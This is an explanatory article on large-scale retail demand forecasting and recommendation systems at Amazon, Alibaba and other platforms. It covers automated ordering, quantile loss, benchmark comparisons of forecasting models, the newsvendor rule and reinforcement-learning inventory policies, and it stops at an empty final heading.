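# Large-scale demand forecasting and personalization systems, and the safety of their automated decisions

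## Forecasts, recommendations and decisions made without a person

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of a product customers will want over a coming period. Personalization means choosing what each customer sees (products, videos, posts, advertisements) based on what that customer and others did before. Large retailers and online platforms do both with machine learning, which is software that relies on patterns in past data rather than rules programmers wrote one by one. They also act on most of the results without a person looking at them, using forecasts to place purchase orders and predicted clicks to choose what appears on a page.

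Amazon uses both forecasting and recommendation systems to sell a blouse. In KQED's *Optimized Prime*, an NPR story from 2018, Jenny Freshwater, a software director in Amazon's supply-chain group, explained that her team has to predict how many blouses customers will buy in each size and colour, and where to keep the stock so that it is close to them. The forecast therefore determines how many units Amazon orders and which warehouse holds them. Retailers count each combination of size and colour as a separate stock-keeping unit, or SKU, so a blouse in six sizes and eight colours needs 48 forecasts, or 960 if each of 20 warehouses needs its own. The recommender determines which shoppers come across the blouse.

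### The cycle that both systems share

Forecasting and recommendation systems follow the same five steps. The system receives signals, a model (a mathematical function) uses them to predict a number, a rule turns that number into an action, the system logs what happened, and engineers retrain the model on the longer record.

| Step | Ordering the blouse | Recommending the blouse |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Past sales, price, season, planned promotions | Clicks, searches and purchases by this shopper and others |
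| Prediction | Demand over the coming weeks, per SKU and warehouse | The chance that this shopper clicks or buys |
| Rule | Order whatever is missing from a target stock level | Show the items with the highest scores |
| Outcome | Units sold, days out of stock, units left over | A click, a purchase or nothing |
| Retraining | New sales join the training data | New clicks join the training data |

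An ordering policy is a rule that turns the current stock and the available information into an order quantity. For example, a policy with a target of 120 medium blue blouses at one warehouse orders 40 when 50 are in stock and 30 are on the way. A recommender's rule can be even simpler, since it may only sort items. At the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, the ranking model scores 512 candidate items for every request, according to *UniFormer* (2026).

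The ordering and recommendation cycles run at different speeds. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba aims to retrain its ordering model every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data. On Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, *PI2I* (2026) reports that a click on a product page immediately triggers a new round of candidate selection, so the next recommendations reflect the click. The click changes the recommendation model's input, but the model itself doesn't change until it is next trained.

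Once a system is live, its own actions supply part of its training data. *TGR* (2026) describes an example at Tencent. After the full release of a new recommender component, the items it had shown and users' reactions to them gradually entered the training data. The paper gives this as one plausible reason why the long-run gains exceeded those of the original two-week test. Mistakes can also enter the training data this way and be repeated. The recommender and the forecaster can affect each other's data too. If the recommender shows a blouse to more people, for example, the forecaster counts the extra sales as demand.

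### The basic terms

A model begins as a formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. Alibaba's ordering models have up to billions of them. During **training**, software runs the model on past cases with known outcomes, measures how far off the predictions were, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times.

The **loss function** is the formula, chosen by people, that measures how far a forecast is from actual demand. Suppose the forecast for the blouse is 100 units. If demand is 120, 20 customers go without one, and if demand is 80, 20 blouses are left in the warehouse. A loss function can treat the two errors as equally bad, or it can give more weight to the unserved customers, in which case training pushes the forecasts upwards. The choice matters a good deal in practice. Kari Torkkola, a scientist on Amazon's forecasting team, recalls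 in Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon’s forecasting algorithm* that the team's early neural networks did not beat the existing system. The improvement came when the team trained a network on the same measure it used to judge forecasts.

A **neural network** is a model built from layers of simple calculations, each layer working on the output of the one before. It is attractive in practice because it can find useful patterns in fairly raw data, whereas older methods needed staff to define the input variables by hand.

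An **embedding** is a list of numbers that stands for a user or a product. In a simplified example with two numbers per list (real embeddings are much longer), a shopper might be (0.9, 0.1), the blouse (0.8, 0.2) and a power drill (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the lists position by position and adding the results gives 0.74 for the shopper and the blouse, and 0.18 for the shopper and the drill, so the blouse ranks higher. The numbers are learned in training, without anyone assigning a meaning to each position, and products that attract the same people tend to end up with similar lists.

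A **transformer** is a neural network with a mechanism called attention, which computes how much weight to give each part of the input when interpreting the others. Researchers developed transformers for language, where a word's meaning depends on other words in the sentence. When forecasting sales for this December, a transformer can give heavy weight to sales from last December. Amazon has used transformers for forecasting since 2020.

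**Calibration** is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual outcomes. If a model gives 10,000 recommendations a 3% chance of a click each, about 300 clicks should follow. A quantile forecast gives the level that demand will stay below with a stated probability, so demand should exceed a well-calibrated 90% forecast about one time in ten. A recommender that only sorts items still produces the right page if all its probabilities are twice as high as they should be, but an error in an ordering system's forecast changes how much the company buys.

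An **A/B test** is an experiment that randomly assigns users, products or markets to the old or the new system. *PI2I* reports one on 5% of Taobao's traffic over 15 days. The control group got recommendations from the existing candidate-selection methods, and the test group got them from those methods plus the new one. Transactions were 1.05% higher in the test group. Because assignment was random, the engineers could attribute the difference to the new method, within the limits of statistical noise. The figure comes from Alibaba itself, and nearly all published results of this type come from the platform that ran the test, since only the platform can run it.

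### How the person left the decision

Amazon also introduced automated buying through randomised trials, but it randomised products rather than users. According to Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, the company's supply-chain team managed some media products in the traditional way and others by algorithm for several months. Staff could override the algorithm but did so only a small percentage of the time. Around 2014, Amazon fully automated whole product categories. Amazon says that in-stock rates improved and costs fell.

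Former and current employees described the same change to Bloomberg in *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (Los Angeles Times, 2018). At first, a manager who heard from a brand about an upcoming marketing campaign could simply raise the order. Later, anyone who overrode the system had to justify it, and people became reluctant to do so. Overrides like this often draw on information the model lacks, such as the planned campaign, so a low override rate may mean either that the algorithm needs little correction or that employees find correcting it more trouble than it is worth.

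Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's first director of machine learning, said in a book excerpt in TheWrap that the managers who stayed now look for faulty inputs instead of deciding how many units to buy. He said one manager covers 10,000 to 100,000 products, up from a few hundred two decades earlier, though an Amazon spokesperson said these numbers were only an example.

In recommendation, people are further removed from individual decisions. They choose which changes to the system to try and which to release, and part of that work is now automated. *AutoLR* (2026) describes AI agents that propose changes to a recommender, debate them and test them offline. The paper's audit counted 1,586 completed evaluations. Engineers picked the candidates for live testing, and people kept authority over A/B tests and full releases.

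### How many decisions

Amazon says that it forecasts demand for more than 400 million products each day. This is more a long-standing round number than a fresh count. An older AWS post, *Amazon Forecast can now use Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs)*, which refers to a 2019 keynote, gives the same figure, and a director of the supply-chain group repeated it to Inside Retail (2025). An Amazon job notice, *Sr Technical Product Manager, SCOT Forecasting*, instead describes forecasts for tens of millions of products up to a year ahead, which automatically order "hundreds of millions worth of inventory weekly". The two figures may count different things, since a site can list many products that it rarely needs to restock.

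Alibaba's figure is smaller but better defined. Xie and colleagues report that, as of October 2025, a single ordering policy handled replenishment for all the products Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its marketplace for brands. The policy covered over 100,000 SKUs at about 20 warehouses, or more than 1 million SKU-warehouse pairs. In the company's test data, each pair typically comes up for review every four or seven days, which would mean very roughly 140,000 to 250,000 order decisions a day. Some of the paper's contributors work for Alibaba and others at universities.

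Recommenders make decisions at a much higher rate than ordering systems. *CS3* (2026) reports tests in an advertising recommender with over 400 million daily users, where each of the three settings tested peaks above 200,000 requests a second. At that peak, each setting makes about as many decisions in a second as Alibaba's ordering policy makes in a day.

At these volumes, people cannot review every decision. Spending ten seconds on each of 400 million forecasts would take 1.1 million hours, or a full working day for about 140,000 people. People instead have to control the system through its inputs, its loss function, the rules that cap an order, and the samples they inspect.

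### Two ways to go wrong

An **error** occurs when a system misses its own target. For example, a model forecasts demand for 100 blouses, but 300 people want one, so the store runs out.

**Unintended optimisation** is success at a target that is not what the owner or the users wanted. It arises because most systems pursue a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. *UniFormer* judged its new ranking model by time in the app, watch time, likes and comments, and time in the app rose by 0.10% on Kuaishou and 0.26% on Kuaishou Lite. People may have stayed longer because the videos were better, or they may have stayed longer than they would have chosen to on reflection, and time in the app would rise either way.

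Ordering systems also rely on proxies. Alibaba cannot easily put a price on a lost sale, partly because it does not observe what customers would have bought had an item been in stock. It therefore scores its policy on the share of days that end in a stockout and on how long goods sit in the warehouse. The first measure counts a stockout day the same whether one customer or a thousand go without the item, so a policy could in principle improve its score by keeping ten slow sellers in stock while a bestseller runs out. This possibility follows from the measure's definition; Xie and colleagues do not report it happening.

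Errors tend to appear in the company's own figures, as missed forecasts or unsold goods. Unintended optimisation appears there as an improvement, and a release that increases watching time will pass an A/B test on that metric. To find the problem, someone has to measure something that the system does not optimise. The two can be hard to tell apart. A forecaster trained on sales records can predict sales very well and still miss demand, because the records leave out customers who found the product out of stock (censored demand). This is an error only if the target was demand.

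### What scale does to a small error rate

If 0.1% of Amazon's 400 million daily forecasts were badly wrong, a rate assumed only for illustration, there would be 400,000 bad forecasts a day. Not all of them would do damage, since many products need no order that day. With the job notice's count of tens of millions of products, the same rate would still give tens of thousands of bad forecasts.

Whether the errors occur together matters more than their average rate. The forecasts come from one model with shared inputs, so a single gap or fault can affect many of them at once and in the same direction. An average of 0.1% is compatible with 99 days without a bad forecast and one day with 40 million. If each forecast went wrong independently, the daily total would have a standard deviation of about 630, and nearly every day would be within 2,000 of 400,000. Forecasts that were too high would also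 partly offset those that were too low, and a company could budget for the loss much as an insurer does.

Amazon employees have described small versions of this. Inside Retail reports that the company's model repeatedly made errors on clear backpacks across the United States because it did not account for Taylor Swift's tour and stadium bag rules. Misspelt colour names once caused errors in the forecasts for white socks and other basic clothes. Errors in the same direction also add up. Salal Humair, a vice president in the supply-chain group, told Amazon Science that a few percentage points in the company's overall forecast equal several warehouses' worth of goods.

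Unintended optimisation makes many decisions wrong at once, even when no input is faulty. A ranking model's scores all depend on the same training target, so if that target is watching time, and watching time is a poor measure of what viewers want, all 512 scores in every request are distorted until someone changes the target.

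## How a demand forecast is made for millions of products

For years Amazon forecast demand without one shared model. In 2008 it used textbook time-series methods, which predict a product's sales only from that product's own past sales. In exponential smoothing, a typical example, a weight of 0.3 on the newest week, a running level of 100 and latest sales of 120 give a next forecast of 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 100 = 106.

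According to Amazon Science, these methods worked for products with steady demand but failed for new products and strongly seasonal ones. The team patched the system with one component for seasonal goods such as winter jackets, another for price drops, and a "Distribution Engine" that used past errors to put a range around each single-number forecast. Staff also assigned some product groups to specialised models. Kari Torkkola, who later replaced this system, recalls that it was very hard to maintain.

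### One model for the whole catalogue

Torkkola had noticed that products in different categories often sell in similar ways. A new laptop tends to follow the pattern of earlier launches. He used demand, sales, product category and page views as input variables to train a single random forest on all products. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts past cases by simple questions (did page views rise last week?) and predicts from the cases in the same group. Pooling the data helps most with products that have short sales records. For a jacket first sold in March, the forest can predict winter demand from the winter sales of thousands of other jackets.

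The production version, the Sparse Quantile Random Forest, produced quantile forecasts for millions of products, but staff still had to design its inputs by hand. Amazon's early neural networks failed to beat it. The first to do so was a feed-forward network, in which calculations run in one direction from input to output. The team trained this network to minimise quantile loss over several future periods, and it still used the forest's hand-designed inputs.

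MQ-RNN/CNN, which Amazon's researchers published in 2018, removed the handmade inputs. It combined recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a summary forward, with convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors along the sequence. Amazon says this single design outperformed a dozen older systems. MQTransformer followed in December 2020, with attention mechanisms that let the system use its own past errors. Amazon says it made forecasts more accurate and less volatile.

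Amazon Science also claims "a 15-fold improvement in forecast accuracy" from the move to a unified network. It gives no metric, data set or baseline, so nobody outside the company can check the figure. A 15-fold reduction in ordinary forecast error would be extraordinary, so Amazon may have measured something else. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026) compared about ten methods on nine public data sets and found that simply repeating last season's sales gave errors only 1.5 to 2.5 times as large as the best method's.

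### Inside a multi-horizon quantile network

To forecast demand for one blouse in medium blue, a network of this type takes three groups of inputs. The first is past data on weekly sales, prices and page views. The second is fixed attributes, such as category, brand, size and colour. The third is what the retailer already knows about the future, including holidays and planned promotions.

The network compresses a product's history into a list of numbers. It combines that list with the product's attributes and the known events of each coming week, then outputs several quantiles of demand for each week. For a blouse, the 10%, 50% and 90% forecasts might be 60, 95 and 160 units in a week with a promotion, and 30, 50 and 85 in the quieter week after.

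A "multi-horizon" network forecasts all the future weeks at once. The alternative is to predict one stretch, feed the prediction back in as though it were real sales, and predict the next, so errors build on earlier errors. Iyer and Dabbeeru tried both ways over 52 weeks. Forecasting the whole year directly made their neural network more accurate on all seven data sets and their tree-based model more accurate on four.

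Training needs a loss function that rewards the right quantile. For a target probability *t*, actual demand *y* and forecast *q*, the quantile loss is

$$L_t(y,q) = \max\big(t(y-q),\ (t-1)(y-q)\big)$$

Suppose *t* is 0.9 and the forecast is 100. If demand is 120, the two terms are 0.9 × 20 = 18 and −0.1 × 20 = −2, so the loss is 18. If demand is 80, the terms are −18 and 2, so the loss is 2. The loss is therefore nine times as large when the forecast is 20 units too low as when it is 20 units too high.

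This imbalance pushes the forecast to the 90% level. Suppose demand exceeds the current forecast in 30% of weeks. Raising the forecast by one unit lowers the loss by 0.9 in those weeks and raises it by 0.1 in the other 70%. The average loss falls by 0.27 − 0.07 = 0.20 per week, so training moves the forecast up. This reduction reaches zero when demand exceeds the forecast in 10% of weeks. With *t* = 0.5, both kinds of error are penalised equally, and the forecast settles at the median. Training minimises the sum of this loss over every product, week and quantile.

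Quantiles for single products don't add up to quantiles for a store. The sum of a thousand products' 90% quantiles is usually far above the store's 90% quantile, because the products rarely all sell well in the same week. Forecasters also need to check a range at the level where someone will use it. Iyer and Dabbeeru built 80% ranges from each model's earlier errors. For single items in single stores, the ranges contained 79% of actual sales on average, but for whole stores they contained only 65% to 68%.

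### From M5 to pretrained models

M5, a 2020 competition on Walmart sales data, became the standard benchmark for retail forecasting. Entrants forecast daily sales 28 days ahead for 3,049 items in 10 stores, or 30,490 series. A forecast's score was its error divided by the typical day-to-day change in past sales, so a score of 1 meant errors about as large as that change. The organisers weighted each series by its dollar sales and averaged the scores over twelve levels of aggregation, from one item in one store up to the whole chain.

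Gradient-boosted trees dominated the top of the ranking. This method builds decision trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The winner averaged several models made with LightGBM, a popular program for this method, and scored 0.520. *AME-TS* (2026) reports 0.506 for a much newer neural network after further training on M5 data. That is an improvement of under 3% in six years, and the test's answers had been public for most of that time.

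The newer network is a pretrained time-series model. Developers train such a model once on a large mix of series from many fields, and users can then apply it to new data without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. This would spare a retailer most of the work of building a forecaster. Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai are among the best-known models of this kind.

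In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) tested their own model on fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks from retail, energy, healthcare and other fields. They measured skill as the average percentage improvement over repeating last season's values. Chronos-2 scored 11.8 points higher than CatBoost, another gradient-boosting program and the best of the models that need training on each task, and 5.2 points higher than TimesFM 2.5. It forecast 100 series in under a second on a mid-range graphics processor. These scores are averages across all fields, so the model with the highest score may not be the best choice for a shop.

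In Iyer and Dabbeeru's comparison, which uses only retail data, tree-based models do better. The table gives the comparison's error scores in the M5 style, averaged over levels, where lower is better. For Dominick's, a Chicago grocery chain, each score is the mean of the six product categories they tested.

| Method | M5 (Walmart) | Favorita (Ecuador) | Breakfast at the Frat | Dominick's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
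| LightGBM, tuned | 0.697 | 0.448 | 0.494 | 0.602 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 1.155 | 0.901 | 0.571 | 0.732 |
| TimesFM 2.5 with planned prices and events | 0.982 | 0.501 | 0.482 | 0.685 |
| TimesFM 2.5, past sales only | 0.964 | 0.518 | 0.691 | 0.807 |
| Chronos-Bolt, past sales only | 1.184 | 0.595 | 0.722 | 1.046 |
| Last season's sales repeated | 1.146 | 0.662 | 1.038 | 1.153 |

The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a deep network trained on each retailer's data, did worse than LightGBM on every dataset. On M5 and Favorita, it also did worse than a simple baseline that repeats last season's sales. Chronos-Bolt, a faster relative of the original Chronos, did worse than the same baseline on M5. TimesFM with the retailer's plan came closest to LightGBM and narrowly beat it on Breakfast at the Frat, a set of 55 breakfast items.

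The comparison was uneven because the researchers made 557 tuning runs for LightGBM but ran the deep network and the pretrained models untuned. They also did not test Chronos-2 or Moirai. However, *AME-TS* notes that many pretrained models had M5 in their training data, and if the models tested here had that advantage, LightGBM's lead on M5 is more notable. Unlike fev-bench, the scoring also gives more weight to products and stores with high revenue. Given these differences, both results can be right. A pretrained model looks like a good first choice for someone with many unrelated series and little time, while a large retailer with years of its own sales and promotion records still has good reason to train tree models.

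*Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026) reports forecast errors for Moirai-Large and Prophet, a much older statistical tool, on M5 sales added up by state. Moirai-Large had higher errors in both daily tests (0.794 against 0.525, and 0.879 against 0.859) but lower errors in all four weekly and monthly tests.

Information about known future events accounts for much of the difference between pretrained models. Giving TimesFM the promotion plan cut its mean error on Dominick's from 0.807 to 0.685, but raised it slightly on M5. *$t_0$* (2026) reports that such inputs raised another pretrained model's skill by 6.3 points on the fev-bench tasks that have them.

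In Iyer and Dabbeeru's main comparison, the most accurate forecast was usually an equally weighted average of forecasts from LightGBM and their own "world model", a neural network that keeps a running state for each item and updates it period by period under the planned prices and promotions. The average beat every untuned model on all nine data sets. Training each model on several data sets together, including other categories from the same grocery chain, did not help. Errors fell by at most 0.003 and in one case rose by 0.215. Amazon's gains from training across categories may depend on its catalogue, which has far more short-lived products than a grocery chain's.

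One pretrained model, Timestral, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, failed badly on Dominick's painkillers when it had the promotion plan. It scored 13.892, against 0.723 for TimesFM. Iyer and Dabbeeru used the mean of its predicted quantiles as the forecast, and a few extreme upper quantiles dominated that mean. A retailer who chose a model by its average rank on a general benchmark could easily miss a fault like this.

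### New products, promotions and price changes

For a product with no sales, the model can use only the product's attributes, perhaps some page views, and the records of similar launches. Iyer and Dabbeeru tested an easier case instead, in which an item has recent sales but was missing from the training data. They withheld a fifth of the items from training, then gave the trained models those items' recent sales.

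For items withheld from training, LightGBM forecast only 66% to 93% of actual sales, because it used item names as an input and these items' names were not in its training data. The world model, which depends more on recent sales, forecast 89% to 104%. Refitting LightGBM without item names brought its forecasts to between 85% and 105% of actual sales, but made it less accurate on the items it had trained on.

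*One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the same trade-off. Szabłowski used a single CatBoost forecaster to win VN2, a contest in which entrants ordered stock for 599 store-product pairs. He included product and store identifiers because they improved his score, but he warns that live systems usually do better with broader categories because they keep receiving new products. If a model forecast every new product a third too low, the whole new range would be understocked at once.

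Promotions are easier in one respect, since the retailer knows the plan in advance, but their effect varies widely between retailers. When Iyer and Dabbeeru removed all planned events, promotions and price changes from the inputs, LightGBM's forecasts for the affected periods fell by 73% on Dominick's soft drinks but only 4% on M5. In weeks with price cuts, LightGBM beat the world model on most of the Dominick's categories.

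Shoppers stock up during a promotion and often buy less in the weeks afterwards. When the researchers added an artificial one-period promotion, the world model also raised its forecast for the following period on six of eight data sets, by up to 54%. An ordering system that used this forecast would order more stock just as demand fell.

Past data also don't reliably show what would happen at a new price, because retailers don't choose promotion weeks at random. They may cut the price of soft drinks before a hot holiday weekend, when sales would have risen anyway. A model can forecast sales for such weekends well and still overstate how much the price cut raised them. This error matters little when a company orders stock under a fixed pricing plan, but much more when it uses the forecast to choose the price, as the fashion retailer Zalando does.

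### Products that rarely sell

Many products sell nothing in most periods. In the VN2 data, 43% of the weekly records are zero, some because the item was out of stock. A median forecast carries very little information about such products, because the median is zero whenever the chance of a sale is below 50%. A day with a 1% chance of a sale therefore gets the same forecast as a day with a 49% chance.

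*When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested how well pretrained models predict the timing of rare sales. On five sparse data sets, including M5 and Favorita, it scored how well each of 12 models, including Chronos-2, TimesFM and Moirai, ranked the next 64 periods by the likelihood of a sale. A score of 0 equals random order and 1 is a perfect ranking. The study compared the models with a simple reference that needs no model training, such as how often sales had fallen on each day of the week.

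On M5, the reference scored 0.043, the typical pretrained model scored 0.005 lower, and the best scored 0.013 higher. On Favorita, the reference scored 0.103, the typical model scored 0.007 higher, and the best scored 0.023 higher. On a second measure, which gives equal weight to every pair of a period with a sale and a period without one, the typical model scored below the reference on all five data sets. The reference's low scores suggest that the timing of rare sales is hard to predict from history.

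Part of the weakness comes from the published output, which is a median for seven of the 12 models. Schoess and von Wangenheim trained a small classifier on the internal numbers of six of the models, and it ranked sale days better than the model's own forecast in 29 of 30 comparisons. The best classifier beat the reference by 0.033 on M5 and 0.092 on Favorita. Averaging a model's quantiles instead of reporting the median also helped in most cases and required no training.

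Retail-trained models also have trouble predicting periods without sales. Iyer and Dabbeeru calculated the probability of no sale from their forecast ranges and measured the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, where lower is better. LightGBM and the world model each scored 0.190, while simply using the share of periods without sales in each product's previous year scored 0.138. They had built the ranges from past errors, so a model trained specifically to predict periods without sales might do better.

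### Why a more accurate forecast can produce worse orders

Suppose a spare part sells nothing in seven months out of ten and 10 units in each of the other three. A forecast of zero every month has an average error of 3 units. A forecast of 3, the average monthly sales, is off by 3 units in seven months and by 7 in three, for an average error of 4.2. By this measure the forecast of zero is more accurate, but a company that followed it would never stock the part.

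Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, found that forecasting methods with a better accuracy rank tended to result in fewer filled orders (a rank correlation of −0.555). They ran 38 methods through the same ordering rule and replayed 20,330 real orders from a company that supplies spare parts under contract. An order counted as filled only if every part in it was available.

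| Method | Accuracy rank of 38 | Orders filled completely | Stock held, relative to repeating the last month's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 1 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt (small) | 3 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM | 8 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Moirai | 34 | 72% | 1.38 |
| Croston's method | 35 | 86% | 1.42 |

Croston's method, a classic technique for forecasting rare sales, separately estimates the size of orders and the time between them. It overestimated demand for most parts, which lowered its accuracy ranking but left parts in stock when orders came. The more accurate pretrained models underestimated demand, which left too little stock.

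Chin and colleagues traced part of the shortfall in Chronos-2, which they tested separately, to a scaling step. The model centres each series on its average, and for these parts the many months without demand pull that average towards zero. Centring on the average of only the months with demand raised the share of filled orders from 54% to 63% without retraining, but it also increased the measured forecast error from 0.831 to 0.948.

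This result is limited because the higher fill rates came with more stock and every method used the same ordering rule. When the researchers gave each method its own cost-optimal safety margin, the correlation shrank to −0.278, which could be chance. On M5, where empty months are far less common, the correlation was positive (0.359, using a simpler measure of service), so more accurate methods served customers better there. Similarly, in Iyer and Dabbeeru's simulated store orders, their average, which was usually more accurate than LightGBM alone, also produced lower ordering losses on six of nine data sets.

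Even for ordinary products, though, an error score doesn't measure cost. In VN2, a missed sale cost five times as much as a unit left over for a week, while many common accuracy scores treat the two errors alike. Szabłowski adds that total error figures can favour high-volume products and hide poor forecasts for low-volume ones. Forecasts can also err in the same direction in successive weeks while a delivery is on its way, so a store needs more spare stock than the weekly error suggests. Amazon's forecasting team had a similar concern after MQTransformer, and Amazon Science describes it as working on models that optimise directly for savings, so that better forecasts would lead to lower costs.

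## How a forecast becomes an order or a price

A forecast gives a range of possible demand, but a purchase order needs a single number. The best number depends on how much it costs to order too much or too little. The standard way to calculate it is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who decides each morning how many newspapers to buy and can't sell the leftovers the next day.

### The newsvendor rule

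Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs a retailer *b* and each leftover unit costs *h*. The retailer plans to order *q* units and considers adding one more. If demand turns out higher than *q*, the extra unit saves *b*. If not, it costs *h*. Writing *F(q)* for the probability that demand is no higher than *q*, the extra unit is worth buying as long as

$$b\,(1-F(q)) > h\,F(q)$$

The two sides become equal at the best order, *q\**, where

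$$F(q^*) = \frac{b}{b+h}$$

The retailer should therefore order the quantile of demand whose level is the shortage cost divided by the sum of both costs. A forecaster trained on quantile loss at this level outputs the order quantity directly.

If a missed sale costs $6 and a leftover unit costs $2, the ratio is 6/(6+2), or 0.75, so the retailer orders the 75th percentile of demand. If demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, that is about 113 units, 13 more than mean demand.

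Now suppose someone enters the leftover cost as 0.2 instead of 2. The ratio becomes 6/6.2, or 0.968, and the order rises to about 137. The forecast doesn't change, so its error scores don't reveal the mistake. Average leftovers rise from 16 to 37 units, and the expected combined cost of shortages and leftovers rises from $51 to $76. Shortages fall from 25% of periods to 3%, so a manager who watches only availability sees an improvement. If 10,000 products like this one take their leftover cost from the same field, the company orders about 235,000 units too many in one round, with no under-ordering elsewhere to offset them.

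Most shops can still sell leftover goods the following week, so a leftover costs them much less than a wasted newspaper. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple rule of this kind, used as a benchmark at Amazon. The shortage cost is the profit margin, and the leftover cost is only the cost of tying up money for one more period. For a product that costs $12 and sells for $20, with money costing 1% per period, the ratio is 8/(8 + 0.12), or 98.5%. The forecaster supplied only the 50% and 90% quantiles, and the researchers fitted a curve to estimate the others. An order at the 98.5% level would therefore depend on the shape of that curve well above the 90% quantile.

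Retailers usually follow a base-stock policy, in which they use the rule to set a target stock level that covers demand until the next delivery and order enough to reach it. The policy works best if customers wait for out-of-stock products, but surveys cited by Madeka and colleagues suggest that only 15% to 23% are willing to, so retailers can end up ordering goods for people who have already bought elsewhere. Delivery times also vary, and a later order can arrive before an earlier one. With lost sales and long delivery times, ordering the same amount every week can do better than a base-stock policy.

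### Learning the order directly

The usual approach is forecast-then-optimise, in which one model predicts demand and a separate calculation turns the prediction into an order. The alternative is to train a neural network to output the order directly. Reinforcement learning does this by running an ordering policy many times in a simulator and adjusting it towards orders that earn more. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) report in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* that the direct method did better in an example with realistic, changing demand.

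Madeka and colleagues built their simulator from past records of 80,000 products. It replays 104 weeks of demand, prices and costs. Each simulated week, the network receives a product's history, current stock and outstanding orders, then sets the size of a new order. The simulator adds any deliveries, sells as much as demand and stock allow, and records the week's cash flow, which is price times units sold minus the cost of units ordered. These steps are simple arithmetic, so software can calculate how a small change in any of the network's parameters would change the total cash, and adjust the parameters to raise it.

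Replaying history works only if different orders would have left demand, prices and delivery times unchanged. The researchers considered this assumption reasonable for prices because retailers often match their competitors' prices. For weeks when a product was out of stock, they estimated the missing demand from views of its page.

In a simulated test on 19 later weeks, the learned policy earned 79% of what a policy with perfect foresight would have earned, and the newsvendor rule earned 65%. Rescaling the newsvendor rule to account for delivery times raised its figure to 74%. This simple correction achieved nearly two-thirds of the learned policy's gain over the original rule.

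Amazon then tested the learned policy on 10,000 products for 26 weeks, randomly assigning each product to the new policy or to the existing newsvendor system. The new policy held about 12% less stock (plus or minus 6 percentage points), and the change in revenue was not statistically significant. The test is good evidence that the policy reduced stock, but weaker evidence that sales didn't fall, because the published result gives no range for revenue and a small loss could have gone undetected.

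The simulator assumed that suppliers deliver every order in full in one shipment. In practice, a supplier may send 75 units of an order for 100, split the delivery over several weeks, or accept only whole cases. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2024) added a model of these deliveries and trained a new policy. Compared with a newsvendor baseline in the more realistic simulator, the older type of policy earned 9.6% more and the new one 17.8% more.

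The paper reports three randomised trials. The first is the one already described, with a somewhat different estimate of the stock reduction. The other two tested the new policy. "Reward" in the table is the cash measure used in training.

| Change against the existing system | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | not significant |
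| Sales | not significant | +3.4% | +1.8% |
| Reward | not significant | +3.5% | +2.7% |

The new policy earned more by holding more stock and selling more, so learned ordering doesn't always reduce stock. The gains were far smaller than the 17.8% in the simulator. The comparison isn't exact, since the live control group used Amazon's production system rather than the simulated baseline, but the gap is a reason to discount improvements that a company has measured only in simulation. Before the third trial, simulations had suggested that the policy would hold about as much stock as the existing system, but it held 3.3% more. In the first two trials, orders and stock moved in opposite directions, which is hard to interpret without knowing how much suppliers delivered.

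A policy also learns little about situations that rarely occur in its simulator. Maggiar and colleagues tested learned policies on textbook problems whose best solution is at least partly known. On a problem with two suppliers, the policy came within 0.36% of the best possible result. But in some problems with perishable goods or delivery delays, the policy ordered more of certain products when stock was higher, which makes no sense. The researchers attributed this partly to stock levels that seldom came up in training. To teach a policy when to return goods to a supplier, they had to start some simulations with enough stock to cover up to 20 periods of average demand. A live system could face such excess stock for the first time after a cancelled promotion or a duplicate delivery.

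### Building the old rule into the network

Alibaba's DeepStock deals with this problem by building the base-stock rule into the network. An ordinary policy network outputs an order quantity. DeepStock's network outputs a target stock level, and a fixed formula subtracts the goods already in the warehouse or on their way:

$$\text{order} = \max(\text{target} - \text{total stock},\ 0)$$

Suppose a warehouse has 480 units in stock and 60 on the way, and a badly trained network outputs 500. An ordinary system would order 500 more units, raising the total to 1,040. DeepStock uses 500 as the target for that total, which is already 540, so it orders nothing.

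DeepStock calculates the target as a weighted sum of past demand and forecast demand, each over a short and a long period, plus a constant. The network sets the weights. A weight of 1.5 on a demand forecast adds 15 units to the target for a product with a forecast of 10 and 15,000 for one with a forecast of 10,000, so a single network can handle orders for both. Alibaba's earlier reinforcement-learning system needed separate models for groups of similar products and a dedicated team of scientists to maintain them.

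The formula makes sensible orders easier to learn, but it is not a hard limit. The network also takes current stock as an input, so it could in principle cancel the subtraction by raising its target whenever stock rose. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the formula as a way to bias learning towards sensible behaviour. A company that wants to rule out an order of 10,000 blouses still needs a separate cap.

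In an offline test on 5,000 products, removing both formulas from DeepStock's learning method raised the share of days out of stock by 10.1 percentage points and the holding time by 6.1 days. The best version of a method like Amazon's came much closer to DeepStock, with a share of days out of stock 2.2 percentage points higher but a holding time 2.8 days shorter. Alibaba treats one percentage point of stockouts as roughly equal to two days of holding time, so DeepStock's overall advantage over that method was equal to about a day and a half of holding time. Each method had only ten training attempts, and each attempt took about 24 hours for DeepStock's learning method.

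### How strong the Alibaba evidence is

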